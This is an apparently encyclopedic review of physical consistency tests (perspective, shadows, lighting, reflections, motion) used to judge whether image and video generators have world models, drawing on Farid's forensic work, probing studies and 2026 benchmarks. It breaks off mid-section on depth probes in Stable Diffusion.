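# Physical consistency tests and whether image and video generators have world models

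## World models, surface statistics and what a failed test can show

Image and video generators are machine-learning systems that produce pictures or clips from a text prompt, a starting frame or both. Their output can look like real photography and still show physically impossible things, such as a billiard ball that reverses with nothing near it, or shadows that no single lamp could cast. Researchers look for these errors with physical consistency tests, which check whether an output obeys a rule of geometry or physics that holds in any real scene.

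The tests bear on a dispute about what generators learn. Some hold that a good generator has a world model, meaning an internal representation of a scene's state and how that state changes, which it uses to produce its output. Others hold that it has only learned surface statistics, regularities in how images and videos look, which it can reproduce without representing the scene behind them. The dispute grew after OpenAI presented its generator Sora as a form of world simulation (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). A generator could also fall between these views. For example, it might represent how far away each surface is but have no usable rule for what happens when two things collide.

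### How a generator makes a video

Almost all current text-to-video systems are latent diffusion transformers trained in two stages, according to *SQuad* (2026), a paper on making such systems faster. The first stage produces an autoencoder, a pair of networks. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into frames. *FrameForge* (2026) reports that the encoder in HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open generator from Tencent, shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each and duration by a factor of 4, and keeps 32 numbers for each remaining position. So 3,072 colour values (16 × 16 × 4 pixels with three colour values each) become 32, a 96-fold reduction.

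The second stage trains the diffusion transformer, the network that does the generating. Developers take the latent z₀ of a real video, mix it with random noise ε in some proportion k between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the difference between the noise and the video. In the notation of Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, the mixture and the error to minimise are:

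zₖ = (1 − k)z₀ + kε

error = ‖v(zₖ, k, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

Here v is the network's prediction and c is the condition, usually the text prompt or a conditioning frame, which is a real image the generator has to continue from. Prompts and frames both reach the transformer as lists of numbers that it can use at every step. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise at k = 1 and moves to k = 0 in many small steps, subtracting a little of the network's prediction each time, a process called denoising. The decoder then turns the finished latent into frames.

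That error term measures distance from real footage and does not explicitly include mass, gravity or contact. There are exceptions. *NEWTON* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that developers train further with a reward for physical plausibility or couple to a physics simulator. But even the plain objective leaves the dispute open, because balls fall in regular ways, and a network that somehow computed a ball's speed would make smaller errors on footage of falling balls than one that only matched textures. People have to find out by experiment whether training arrives at such a solution or at a simpler one that does almost as well on common scenes.

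*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these transformers work on all the frames of a clip together, so late frames can influence early ones. Such a model has no stored state that it updates step by step. If it holds a state of the scene at all, it does so implicitly, somewhere in its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output), which makes that state harder to find.

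### Three strengths of the claim

The idea of a world model comes from psychology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before acting. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations to give the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counted it as a model because of its relation-structure, meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter. Resemblance in appearance is irrelevant by that standard, yet it is what developers train image and video generators to produce.

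The term entered machine learning through reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error. Zidan and colleagues trace it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module, the world model, that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber made the idea influential in modern deep learning by training agents entirely inside simulations that a learned model generated. A world model of this kind has an explicit state and an explicit function that computes the next state. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that people now also apply the term to internal representations that capture predictive regularities without any separate function of this sort. A video generator of the usual design could have a world model only in this looser sense.

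"The generator has a world model" can therefore mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

- (a) Readable state: an observer can read the state of the scene, such as the depth of a wall or the speed of a ball, from the activations.
- (b) Used state: that state also helps cause the output, so that changing it changes the video to match.
- (c) General rules: the model also holds rules for how the state changes, and these rules carry over to new situations and agree with each other.

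For claim (c), a new situation must be out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the test. A ball moving under lunar gravity qualifies, but a ball of an unusual colour hardly does. The demand for agreement means that the world model must be coherent, so that its answers to different questions about one scene fit together. Researchers can test this formally in small worlds whose laws they wrote themselves.

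Claims (a) and (b) are close to two conditions that Harding (2023) took from the philosophy of cognitive science in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Under these conditions, part of a network represents a property if it carries information about that property and the system uses the information for its task. Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. This matters for physical consistency tests because a generator could encode the wrong value for a ball's speed and use it to draw the ball. The video would then break a law of motion because of a represented state, so the error would not prove that no such state existed.

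### Probes and interventions

Researchers can test claim (a) with a linear probe. To look for depth, they run the network on many scenes of known depth, save the activations h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the true depth. They then check how well the same formula predicts depth in scenes not used for the fitting. They use a simple formula because a large network might compute depth itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence about the generator.

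Using a simple probe does not remove that worry altogether. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network under study, and *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell structure in the network from the probe's own capacity to fit. It helps to test the same probe on raw pixels or on an untrained network. If it does as well there, training has added nothing that the probe can detect.

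Even a fair and successful probe establishes only claim (a). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the possibility that the information is left over from earlier processing and that no later step uses it. To establish claim (b), researchers must change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on one small network and got different results. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes on its test images. Then they copied activations from an image with two objects into the network's run on an image with one, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying the activation of an object present in both images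 changed the answer, although probes recovered the count from such positions only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations didn't change the answer, so a researcher using only probes would have picked the wrong layer.

The network is a toy model, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. But there is other evidence of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features used by both a probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe.

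Interventions can also mislead. An intervention that fails at one position may have missed a copy of the same information elsewhere. One that succeeds may have changed more than the property of interest, so Harding requires an intervention to leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### From a broken rule to a missing world model

Many physical consistency tests look only at outputs. The argument from a failed test is that a system with a world model would obey the rule, the output breaks the rule, and therefore the system has no world model. This argument is valid, but its first premise is questionable because it assumes that nothing else between the prompt and the experimenter's measurement could have caused the error. The conclusion is also too broad. A ball that bounces wrongly is evidence against general rules for bouncing, but the generator may still have a state for the ball's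 position that can be read out, or even one that it uses.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, examine the same inference for language models. They distinguish performance, how closely behaviour meets a standard on a test, from competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Their cases show that results can depend heavily on how a model is tested. For example, some language models do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when tested on whether they assign the grammatical one a higher probability. With generators, a failure can have at least six causes other than a missing world model.

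Feng and colleagues argue that underspecified prompts, more than limited capacity, are the root cause of physics errors. They point out that "A ball rolls off a table" leaves out the ball's mass, the friction, the height of the table and the initial speed. They built a planner that supplies computed trajectories, key images and fuller prompts, and tries again over several rounds. With the generators themselves unchanged, the share of videos that both matched the prompt and looked physically sensible rose from 30.7% to 37.4% for Google's Veo-3.1, and from 21.4% to 29.7% for the open model LTX-Video. So the prompt accounts for some failures, though part of the gain may come from keeping the best of several attempts. Even with the planner, more than 60% of each model's videos failed to do both.

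A vague prompt also can't explain every physical error. Wu and colleagues define a video as consistent with the world if at least one lawful sequence of scene states and camera positions could have produced it. A vague prompt allows more lawful sequences, and the generator may take any of them, which can explain why a ball lands 20 centimetres from where an experimenter expected it. But a billiard ball that starts moving before the cue arrives is still an error, because no mass or friction would make that happen. Feng and colleagues reply that the generator has to make up a consistent set of values from a single sentence, but a world model would be useful for doing that.

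The decoder can introduce errors after the transformer has finished. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) explains that developers train the autoencoder purely to reconstruct video, and that it returns only an approximation. With 96-fold compression, a thin rod or the exact moment of contact between two balls may be lost. Researchers can easily check for this by passing a real video through the encoder and decoder and running the physical test on the output.

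Each video starts from a random draw, so one bad clip may be due to sampling noise. A test therefore needs many videos of each scene. If most of them break the physical rule being tested, sampling noise doesn't explain the failure.

Training footage causes a subtler problem, since it mixes ordinary recordings with slow motion and time-lapse, usually without labels. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, trained a network to estimate from the motion alone how many frames correspond to a real second. Clips from Veo-3.1-Fast play at 24 frames per second, but the network's average estimate for them was 35.8, which means that events in them take about 1.49 times as long as they should. Because the distance fallen grows with the square of time, an experimenter who measured gravity from an otherwise flawless fall at that playback speed would get 1/1.49², or about 45%, of the true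 value. Gao and colleagues suspect that much of LTX-Video's error is only a matter of playback speed, and that playing its clips at about 46.5 frames per second instead of 24 would largely correct it. Changing the frame rate would not work as a general correction, because the apparent speed also varied a good deal from clip to clip in every generator they tested.

Video generators also learn to produce cuts from edited footage. Wu and colleagues note that a hard cut interrupts the smooth succession of frames without violating any physical law. A test that tracks an object across a cut may mistakenly record that the object vanished.

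A failed test can also result from measurement error. Many benchmarks use vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text, as judges. Gao and colleagues gave several of these models real clips and asked for the true frame rate, which averaged about 39 frames per second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by about 22 on average, and Seed-1.6-Flash answered 30 for every clip. Such a judge could easily mark a video's speed as wrong when it is right. Gao and colleagues' own estimator was off by only 3.5 on real clips, but generated clips may be unlike anything in its training data, so its figures for generators also call for some caution.

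Finally, the generator may have the relevant knowledge but not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from inside language models that had just given a wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had already formed a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), but memorised answers still interfered with it and lowered their test scores. Someone who explains a failed video this way concedes more than with the other explanations, because they keep claim (a) but give up claim (b), at least for that quantity in that scene.

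A defender of world models could use these six explanations to excuse any failure, and "under ideal conditions" can be interpreted loosely. The defender should therefore support each explanation with evidence. Someone who blames the decoder should show that it distorts real videos in the same way, and someone who blames the prompt should show that a fuller prompt removes the error.

### Why a pass is ambiguous too

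An apple in a generated video may fall because the generator has something like a rule for unsupported objects, because it memorised similar footage, or, as Wang and colleagues remark, because the text prompt said that the apple falls. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system that answers sums from a giant table of stored examples is not competent at addition, because the table does not help with a new sum. Video generators learn from enormous collections of footage in which apples fall, balls bounce and water pours, and people outside the companies cannot easily tell which scenes are missing. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that it is hard to distinguish new capabilities from memorised ones in models trained on internet data. Passing a test is therefore most informative when the scene is out of distribution.

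### How far one result should move an opinion

What a result is worth depends on how often systems of each kind would produce it. In odds form:

odds of "no world model" after a failure = odds before × (failure rate without a world model ÷ failure rate with one)

The failure rates below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Each row starts from even odds.

| Kind of test | Fails with a world model | Fails without one | "No world model" after a failure | "World model" after a pass |
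|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for everything | 60% | 95% | 61% | 89% |
| Separates the two well | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Open to memory | 60% | 65% | 52% | 53% |

In the top row, a generator with a world model still fails 60% of the time because of the decoder, the prompt and other factors, while one without a world model fails 95% of the time. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that a generator lacks a world model by only 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to about 61%. If the failure rates were 10% and 90%, a failure would multiply the odds by nine. A pass on the hard test is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a system without a world model would hardly ever pass. A pass loses that advantage when the system can answer from memory, as in the bottom row.

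Repeating a test adds less evidence when the results share sources of error. Five independent failures on the hard test would multiply the odds by about ten, but five clips from one generator are not independent when they share a decoder, a loose style of prompt and an automatic judge. If the judge misreads speed, it may do so in all five clips, and the experimenter would then learn little more from five clips than from one.

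## Perspective, shadows and reflections in DALL-E 2 images

Investigators used physical consistency tests on edited photographs long before image generators existed. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to physics after a forgery from the 2004 US election campaign, according to Longreads (2026), which summarises a profile in *Science*. The forgery combined two photographs to show John Kerry next to Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest. Farid reasoned that the light on two people from different photographs should differ in ways an examiner could detect.

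*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) tested whether images from DALL-E 2, the text-to-image generator OpenAI released in 2022, obey three rules of perspective, for parallel lines, shadows and mirrors. Conventional computer graphics software gets perspective right automatically because it calculates each picture from a 3D model of the scene, the camera and the lights. DALL-E 2 has no explicit model of this kind.

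### Three rules from one camera

All three rules follow from the pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which every ray of light passes through a single point. Put that point at the origin and let Z be the distance straight ahead. A scene point (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at

(x, y) = (f·X/Z, f·Y/Z)

where f, the focal length, sets the scale and x and y count pixels from the image centre. The division by Z makes distant things small. Straight lines in the scene stay straight in the image.

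Now take a line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (Dx, Dy, Dz). After t steps along it, the horizontal position in the image is

x = f·(X₀ + t·Dx) / (Z₀ + t·Dz)

As t grows, X₀ and Z₀ matter less, and x approaches f·Dx/Dz. The same holds for y, so the line runs towards the image point (f·Dx/Dz, f·Dy/Dz), its vanishing point. This point doesn't depend on the starting position, so all parallel lines share it. With f = 1,000 pixels, for example, every edge in the direction (1, 0, 2) runs towards a point 500 pixels to the right of the centre, whether it belongs to a floor tile or a kitchen counter. Parallel lines with Dz = 0 don't recede from the camera, so they stay parallel in the image.

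If lines lie in one plane but point in different directions, their vanishing points all fall on a straight line in the image, called the plane's vanishing line. If (a, b, c) is perpendicular to the plane, every direction in the plane satisfies a·Dx + b·Dy + c·Dz = 0. Multiplying by f/Dz gives a·x + b·y + c·f = 0, the equation of the vanishing line. For a level floor, this line is the horizon. A countertop is parallel to the floor, so it has the same vanishing line even if the counter stands at an angle to the tiles.

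The shadow of a cube's corner lies where the ray of light that just touches the corner would have hit the ground. The lamp, the corner and its shadow are therefore on one straight line in the scene, and also in the image. Lines drawn through several corners and their shadows must all pass through the image of the lamp, whatever surfaces the shadows fall on. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so in sunlight the lines meet at the rays' vanishing point, which is in the lower half of the image when the sun is behind the camera. The rule assumes one dominant light, which is a fair assumption when each object casts a single shadow.

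A flat mirror shows each point as far behind the glass as the real point is in front of it, on a line perpendicular to the glass. The lines joining points to their reflections are therefore parallel. If their direction is (Nx, Ny, Nz), they meet in the image at (f·Nx/Nz, f·Ny/Nz).

An examiner can apply these rules using only matched points, without knowing the focal length, the size of the room or the position of the lamp.

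### A worked shadow test

Suppose a generated picture shows three cubes on a pavement. For each cube, an examiner marks one corner and that corner's shadow. The coordinates in this example are invented and are measured in pixels from the lower left corner of the picture.

| Cube | Shadow point | Corner | Line through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (200, 100) | (300, 300) | y = 2x − 300 |
| B | (500, 100) | (500, 300) | x = 500 |
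| C | (800, 100) | (700, 220) | y = 1,060 − 1.2x |

With a single light, the three lines would meet at one point. Here A and B cross at (500, 700), A and C at (425, 550), and B and C at (500, 460). The crossings are 168, 117 and 240 pixels apart.

Farid gives a formula for the point that comes closest to all the lines at once. If line i passes through pᵢ and nᵢ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the lines is

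v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

In the example v is about (457, 545), and it misses the lines by 30, 43 and 21 pixels.

The examiner may have marked the points slightly wrong. Suppose each mark can be off by two pixels, and that on line A the shadow mark is two pixels too far left and the corner mark two pixels too far right, measured at right angles to the line. The drawn line then shifts sideways by four pixels over the distance between the marks. Line A crosses B at three times that distance from the shadow mark, so it would be off by 3 × 4 − 2 = 10 pixels there. Crossings can move further than this because the lines meet at a slant. But even if all six errors combined to bring the crossings as close together as possible, they would close only about 60 of the 240 pixels between the outermost crossings. To make the three lines meet, every mark would have to be off by about eight pixels in the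 right direction.

The test is much weaker for small objects. If a corner were 50 pixels from its shadow and the light 600 pixels away, the same two-pixel errors could shift the line by 12 × 4 − 2 = 46 pixels. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, an article for the Content Authenticity Initiative, Farid warns that when lines are nearly parallel, the point where they cross is very sensitive to marking errors. He also warns that a lens that bends straight lines can make a genuine photograph fail until the examiner corrects the distortion. He recommends using distinct features, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone.

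### What DALL-E 2 got right and wrong

For the perspective test, Farid generated 25 images with the prompt "A photo of a kitchen with a tiled floor". The lines of the tiled floors met at consistent vanishing points to within a few pixels. But the edges of the countertop, which should have shared a vanishing point with the tile lines running the same way, met at a different point. That point wasn't on the floor's vanishing line either, so a counter standing at an angle to the tiles wouldn't explain the mismatch. All 25 images showed the same pattern.

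The shadow test used 25 DALL-E 2 images of "three cubes on a sidewalk photographed on a sunny day". None of the 25 had shadows consistent with a single light source, though most looked plausible at first glance. In some, a shadow had the wrong shape for its cube or was detached from it. DALL-E 2 did match shadows to the weather, drawing crisp ones for a sunny day and none when the prompt asked for a cloudy one.

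DALL-E 2 did worst with mirrors. Farid asked for a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, again 25 times, and the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene in all but three images. He drew the construction lines on two of the better images, and they didn't meet there either. He suggests that mirror reflections are rarer in the training data than floors and shadows, which is plausible but untested.

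Farid describes the floors and shadows as generally locally consistent but globally inconsistent. The kitchens show this most clearly. A generator could learn to draw convincing tiled floors from many pictures of them, without relating the floor to anything else in the room. But to make the counter's perspective match the floor's, it has to draw both as seen from the same camera.

### Lighting on spheres

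A month later, Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, tested whether the shading in DALL-E 2 images was consistent. The method uses the fact that the brightness of a matte surface depends on which way it faces. With one distant light, the brightness of pixel k is

Iₖ = L·Nₖ + A

where Nₖ is the direction the surface faces, L describes the light and A is the light that arrives evenly from all around. For several lights, Farid replaced this with a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns called spherical harmonics. One is constant, three cover up/down, left/right and front/back, and five capture finer variation. The nine weights describe the lighting. Spheres make the calculation easy because a pixel's position on the disc shows which way the surface faces there, and the many pixels on a sphere are more than enough to fit nine numbers by least squares.

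Farid first compared 50 generated images of a concrete sphere in a garden with 50 photographs of such spheres from the web. The median weights of the two sets agreed fairly well (R² = 0.80, where 1 would be perfect correlation). The two sets differed most clearly in a pattern of light from both in front of and behind the camera, which had a median weight of 0.09 in the generated images and −0.13 in the photographs. The generated images also varied more than the photographs did.

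Farid then generated ten images of gardens with several grey spheres and measured the lighting on five spheres in each, which gave ten pairs per image. The lighting should have been the same on both spheres in a pair, but the correlations were only 0.54 for the constant pattern, 0.69 for the three directional ones and 0.65 for the finer ones. He concluded that the lighting was less consistent within an image than between generated images and photographs.

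That comparison is shaky, because the 0.80 comes from medians over 50 images, in which individual errors average out, while the lower figures come from single spheres. The test also lacked real photographs with several spheres, which would have shown how much scatter the method itself produces. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026), which used the same nine patterns, found a further problem. A photograph shows only the front half of a sphere, which makes front/back lighting hard to separate from overall brightness. In Farid's pairs, the front/back terms were among those that disagreed most. The lighting results are therefore weaker evidence than the shadow results.

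Farid's later article *Photo forensics from lighting environments* reports that the lighting on faces from diffusion models (generators that work by denoising) differs noticeably from the lighting on real faces. For faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, the lighting was nearly indistinguishable from real. Farid attributes the failures of diffusion models to their lack of an explicit 3D model. But the older networks he described in 2022 also lacked one, so this can't be the whole explanation. Portrait lighting may be uniform enough for a generator to imitate.

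### What the failures establish

If a picture has one light source and no lens distortion, and its shadow lines miss a common point by more than marking error allows, then no real scene could have produced it. A single image is enough to establish this. The vague prompt doesn't explain the mismatch, because all three cubes must share whatever sun position the generator picks.

A general claim about DALL-E 2 needs more evidence than 25 failures out of 25 images from one prompt. If the images are independent, that result is still compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 11% for that prompt, at the 95% confidence level. Farid reports similar results from a range of other prompts, but he gives no pixel distances for the failures and did not check the marking procedure on real photographs. Marking errors are unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, particularly since the tiled floors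 passed under the same procedure.

It is harder to infer from the images what happens inside the generator. A painter can pass the vanishing-point test by drawing every receding edge towards one point on the canvas, without working out how deep the room is. A pass would therefore have been weak evidence for a world model. Failing the test doesn't settle whether DALL-E 2 represented the depth of the counter, either.

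The floor and the counter imply different cameras, and the three cubes imply different suns, so DALL-E 2 did not keep the whole picture consistent with one camera and one light source. Training may leave such errors in place because most of the error terms that developers minimise reward image quality or a good match with the prompt, according to *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023).

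In 2022, Farid concluded that DALL-E 2 had some basic understanding of perspective geometry. He thought full consistency might be just a matter of time, since larger generators had been producing more realistic images.

### Newer generators in 2025 and 2026

Farid's public wording was stronger in 2025. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes a TED talk in which he examined an AI-generated picture of four captured soldiers. The picture had no coherent vanishing point, and its shadows were inconsistent with one another. Farid said that AI "fundamentally doesn't model the physics and geometry of the world", but one picture can't support so broad a claim.

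*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, December 2025) shows building edges that should meet at a single vanishing point but don't, in images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion v2.1, and in a frame from a Sora video. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

The best result for a newer system comes from Rückerl's *The Camera Inside the Editor* (September 2026), which tested image editors, systems that change an existing picture according to a written instruction. Rückerl asked Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to cover the floor with a checkerboard in 120 computer-rendered views whose cameras he knew exactly. Excluding edges that were off by more than 1.5°, the painted tile edges pointed at their vanishing points with a median error of 0.26°, compared with 0.11° for a correctly rendered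 board. The camera implied by the board typically matched the true one to within 0.8° in pitch (upward or downward tilt) and 6% in focal length. The editor also lined the board up with the walls. In the two of three scenes where Rückerl could replace the floor with featureless grey, accuracy did not measurably drop, so the editor was not just tracing lines on the old floor.

The floor therefore agreed with the rest of the room, unlike in DALL-E 2's kitchens. The editor had an easier task in one respect, because the room it was given already had correct perspective, whereas DALL-E 2 had to generate the whole scene. The editor also systematically painted views through long lenses as if the lens were wider, and tilted views as if the camera were closer to level. Two other editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and LongCat-Image-Edit, did considerably worse. When Rückerl asked Qwen-Image-Edit to draw the horizon,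 it drew a level line through the middle of the picture. From that test alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the editor had no information about the camera.

Lighting has improved less. In September 2026, Giroux and colleagues masked out spheres in real indoor photographs and had 16 generators from the past four years insert grey spheres in their place. They compared the direction of the light on the generated and real spheres. The median error ranged from about 11° for FLUX.1 Fill to 35° for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer models were no better than older ones, and none beat FLUX.1 Fill, which dates from November 2024. Most models did capture how lighting changes across a room. For 12 of the 16, the difference in light direction between two spheres in one picture differed from the real difference by a median of 5° or less. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that median,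 so individual pictures could be much further off.

Mirrors remain difficult for image generators. *Fill My Mirror* (Basson, Vainer and colleagues, September 2026) blanked out the mirrors in pictures and had FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit fill them in. The reflections often looked good but put doors and furniture in the wrong place. Basson and colleagues point out that filling in a mirror is harder than generating a picture with a mirror from scratch, because a generator making the whole picture can produce a scene whose reflection is easy to draw. Reflections are also hard to score. In the paper's synthetic test scenes, only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average showed something visible elsewhere in the picture, and the rest could be filled in many acceptable ways.

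The most recent evidence on shadows comes from *Where Did the Light Come From?* (October 2026), in which Morita, Kitada and colleagues removed an object's shadow from real photographs and asked the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to add one without specifying its direction. Annotators judged that the new shadow fell in the right direction in 85.9% of scenes. The editor must have taken the direction from other cues, such as neighbouring shadows, the sky or the shading on the object. But the benchmark sorts directions into coarse classes such as left, down and right, which Morita and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as locating a light source. In the worked example above, the line for cube C is only about 13° away from one that would pass through the crossing of A and B, so a coarse test would accept this shadow even though Farid's construction rejects it.

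None of these studies repeats Farid's three constructions on a large random sample from current text-to-image generators. The evidence from 2026 suggests only that at least one image editor can add a floor pattern in nearly correct perspective, and that light directions are still often off by 10° or more and reflections often don't match the room.

Forensic examiners can continue to use the constructions even as generators improve, because real photographs need to pass reliably but not every fake needs to fail. An examiner therefore learns very little about where a picture came from if its shadow lines meet. Longreads reports that in 2026 Farid still asked whether the scene in a suspicious video from Iran was consistent with the physics of the real world. Kupferschmidt's profile of him in *Science*, *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (2026), describes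 the method as increasingly tested by sophisticated fakes. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) automates part of the work by training classifiers on geometric features. Farid has a practical reason to prefer errors that a jury can see, such as shadow lines that fail to meet. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explains that he can't tell a judge and jury that an image is fake because a computer said so, and that he has to show them the specific artifact.

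## Geometry errors in the output and depth inside image generators

Farid marked points by hand, so he could check only small batches of pictures. Sarkar and colleagues instead trained classifiers to look for geometric differences, and compared hundreds of thousands of generated images with photographs. According to the title of their paper, which first appeared in 2023, generative models "don't know Projective Geometry...for now". Four other papers that year reported that image generators carry information about depth and surface orientation. Anand Bhattad co-authored two of them, as well as the paper with Sarkar. Sarkar and colleagues cite those results and suggest that generators can't fully turn what they represent into accurate pictures.

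### Three classifiers without access to pixels

Sarkar and colleagues started with 400,000 photographs of interiors and 125,000 of outdoor scenes. Captioning models described the photographs, and four generators made new images from the captions: Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky-v3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α.

Generated images often contain traces in colour and fine texture that are unrelated to geometry. To exclude these, the team first trained an ordinary classifier on pixels. It distinguished Kandinsky-v3 interiors from photographs with 97.4% accuracy. They then picked out one group of images on which the classifier did no better than chance and another in which it got every image wrong. For interiors, the two groups contained about 4% and 2% of the 315,000 generated test images.

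The geometry classifiers had no access to pixels. Other networks first reduced each image to one of three descriptions, and a separate classifier learned from each:

- a perspective field, which gives the direction of "up" and the angle above or below the horizon at every pixel
- the straight line segments in the image
- the outlines of objects and their shadows

Sarkar and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen photograph. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On the images where the pixel classifier performed at chance, the best geometry classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor scenes.

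These classifiers were trained only on Kandinsky-v3 images. To test them on other generators, Sarkar and colleagues used 1,000 newer photographs from social media and other online sources, along with images generated from the photographs' captions.

| Generator and scene | Perspective fields | Line segments | Objects and shadows | Pixel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, indoor | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
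| PixArt-α, indoor | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| DeepFloyd, indoor | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, outdoor | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| PixArt-α, outdoor | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| DeepFloyd, outdoor | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The pixel classifier did better in every row. Geometry was the more reliable clue only for images selected because they fooled the pixel classifier.

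The DeepFloyd results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky images did little better than chance on DeepFloyd images, while classifiers trained on DeepFloyd images detected those images reliably but did poorly on images from other generators. Classifiers that had learned to recognise violations of projective geometry in general should have transferred better between generators. They may instead have learned patterns specific to particular generators, though different generators could also make different kinds of error. Sarkar and colleagues report that the Kandinsky classifiers did transfer to the commercial generators DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

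### Different from photographs, or wrong?

A classifier can separate two sets of images even if every image in both sets obeys the rules of perspective. Suppose that 70% of generated rooms show the back wall head-on, but only 30% of photographed rooms do. A classifier that checked only for this difference would reach an AUC of 0.70.

Some of the paper's controls are relevant to this problem. Using the same captions makes the two sets similar in content, but a caption like "a bedroom with a large window" doesn't specify the camera's height, tilt or lens. Preselection removes obvious differences in colour and texture. It may also remove some differences in framing, since the pixel classifier received the whole image, but nobody checked this.

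The most direct control gave a simple statistical classifier only basic statistics, such as the number and length of lines, the number of shadows and the average direction of "up". It reached AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75, compared with 0.82 to 0.98 for the full geometry classifiers. So the generated images differ from the photographs in ways that need not involve errors, but the full classifiers also used other information. That information could still reflect framing. For example, if the generators tended to centre the far wall, this would affect the positions of the lines, which the basic statistics leave out.

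This control also seems to come from an earlier version of the paper, in which Sarkar and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion XL, and not to apply to the Kandinsky classifiers. Its AUCs for the full classifiers are identical to those in that version. The control also covered the full test set, not the images that had fooled the pixel classifier.

Using newer photographs also guards against another shortcut. The outdoor training photographs came from two collections of street scenes, one made for driving research, so a classifier could have learned to treat the usual view from a car as a sign of a real photograph. Most outdoor AUCs in the table are low, as expected if the classifiers had learned this shortcut, but the generators in that test were also new to them, so the cause isn't clear.

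Sarkar and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an input that most affected a classifier's answer. In several of their examples, it highlights clear errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different light sources, or buses on one street whose shadows point in opposite directions. They describe other highlighted problems as difficult to confirm but plausible. The clear errors are the paper's best evidence that generated images break geometric rules, but the examples were selected, and the researchers don't report how many flagged images contain such an error.

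A better control would be to render rooms from 3D models, which guarantees correct perspective, and match the framing to that of the generated images. If the classifiers flagged the renderings too, they would be detecting framing. Researchers could also apply Farid's constructions to a random sample of flagged images and photographs. The paper establishes that several generators from 2023 produced lines and shadows with a different distribution from those in photographs, and that some of their images were geometrically impossible. It doesn't establish that the generators had no information about geometry.

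### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth information in Stable Diffusion v1, an open text-to-image generator trained without explicit depth data. They generated images in 15 denoising steps and saved the activations along the way. They then used existing vision networks to label each finished image with a depth map and an outline of its main object. After discarding corrupted and unsuitable images, they fitted linear probes on 246 of the remaining 617 and tested them on the other 371.

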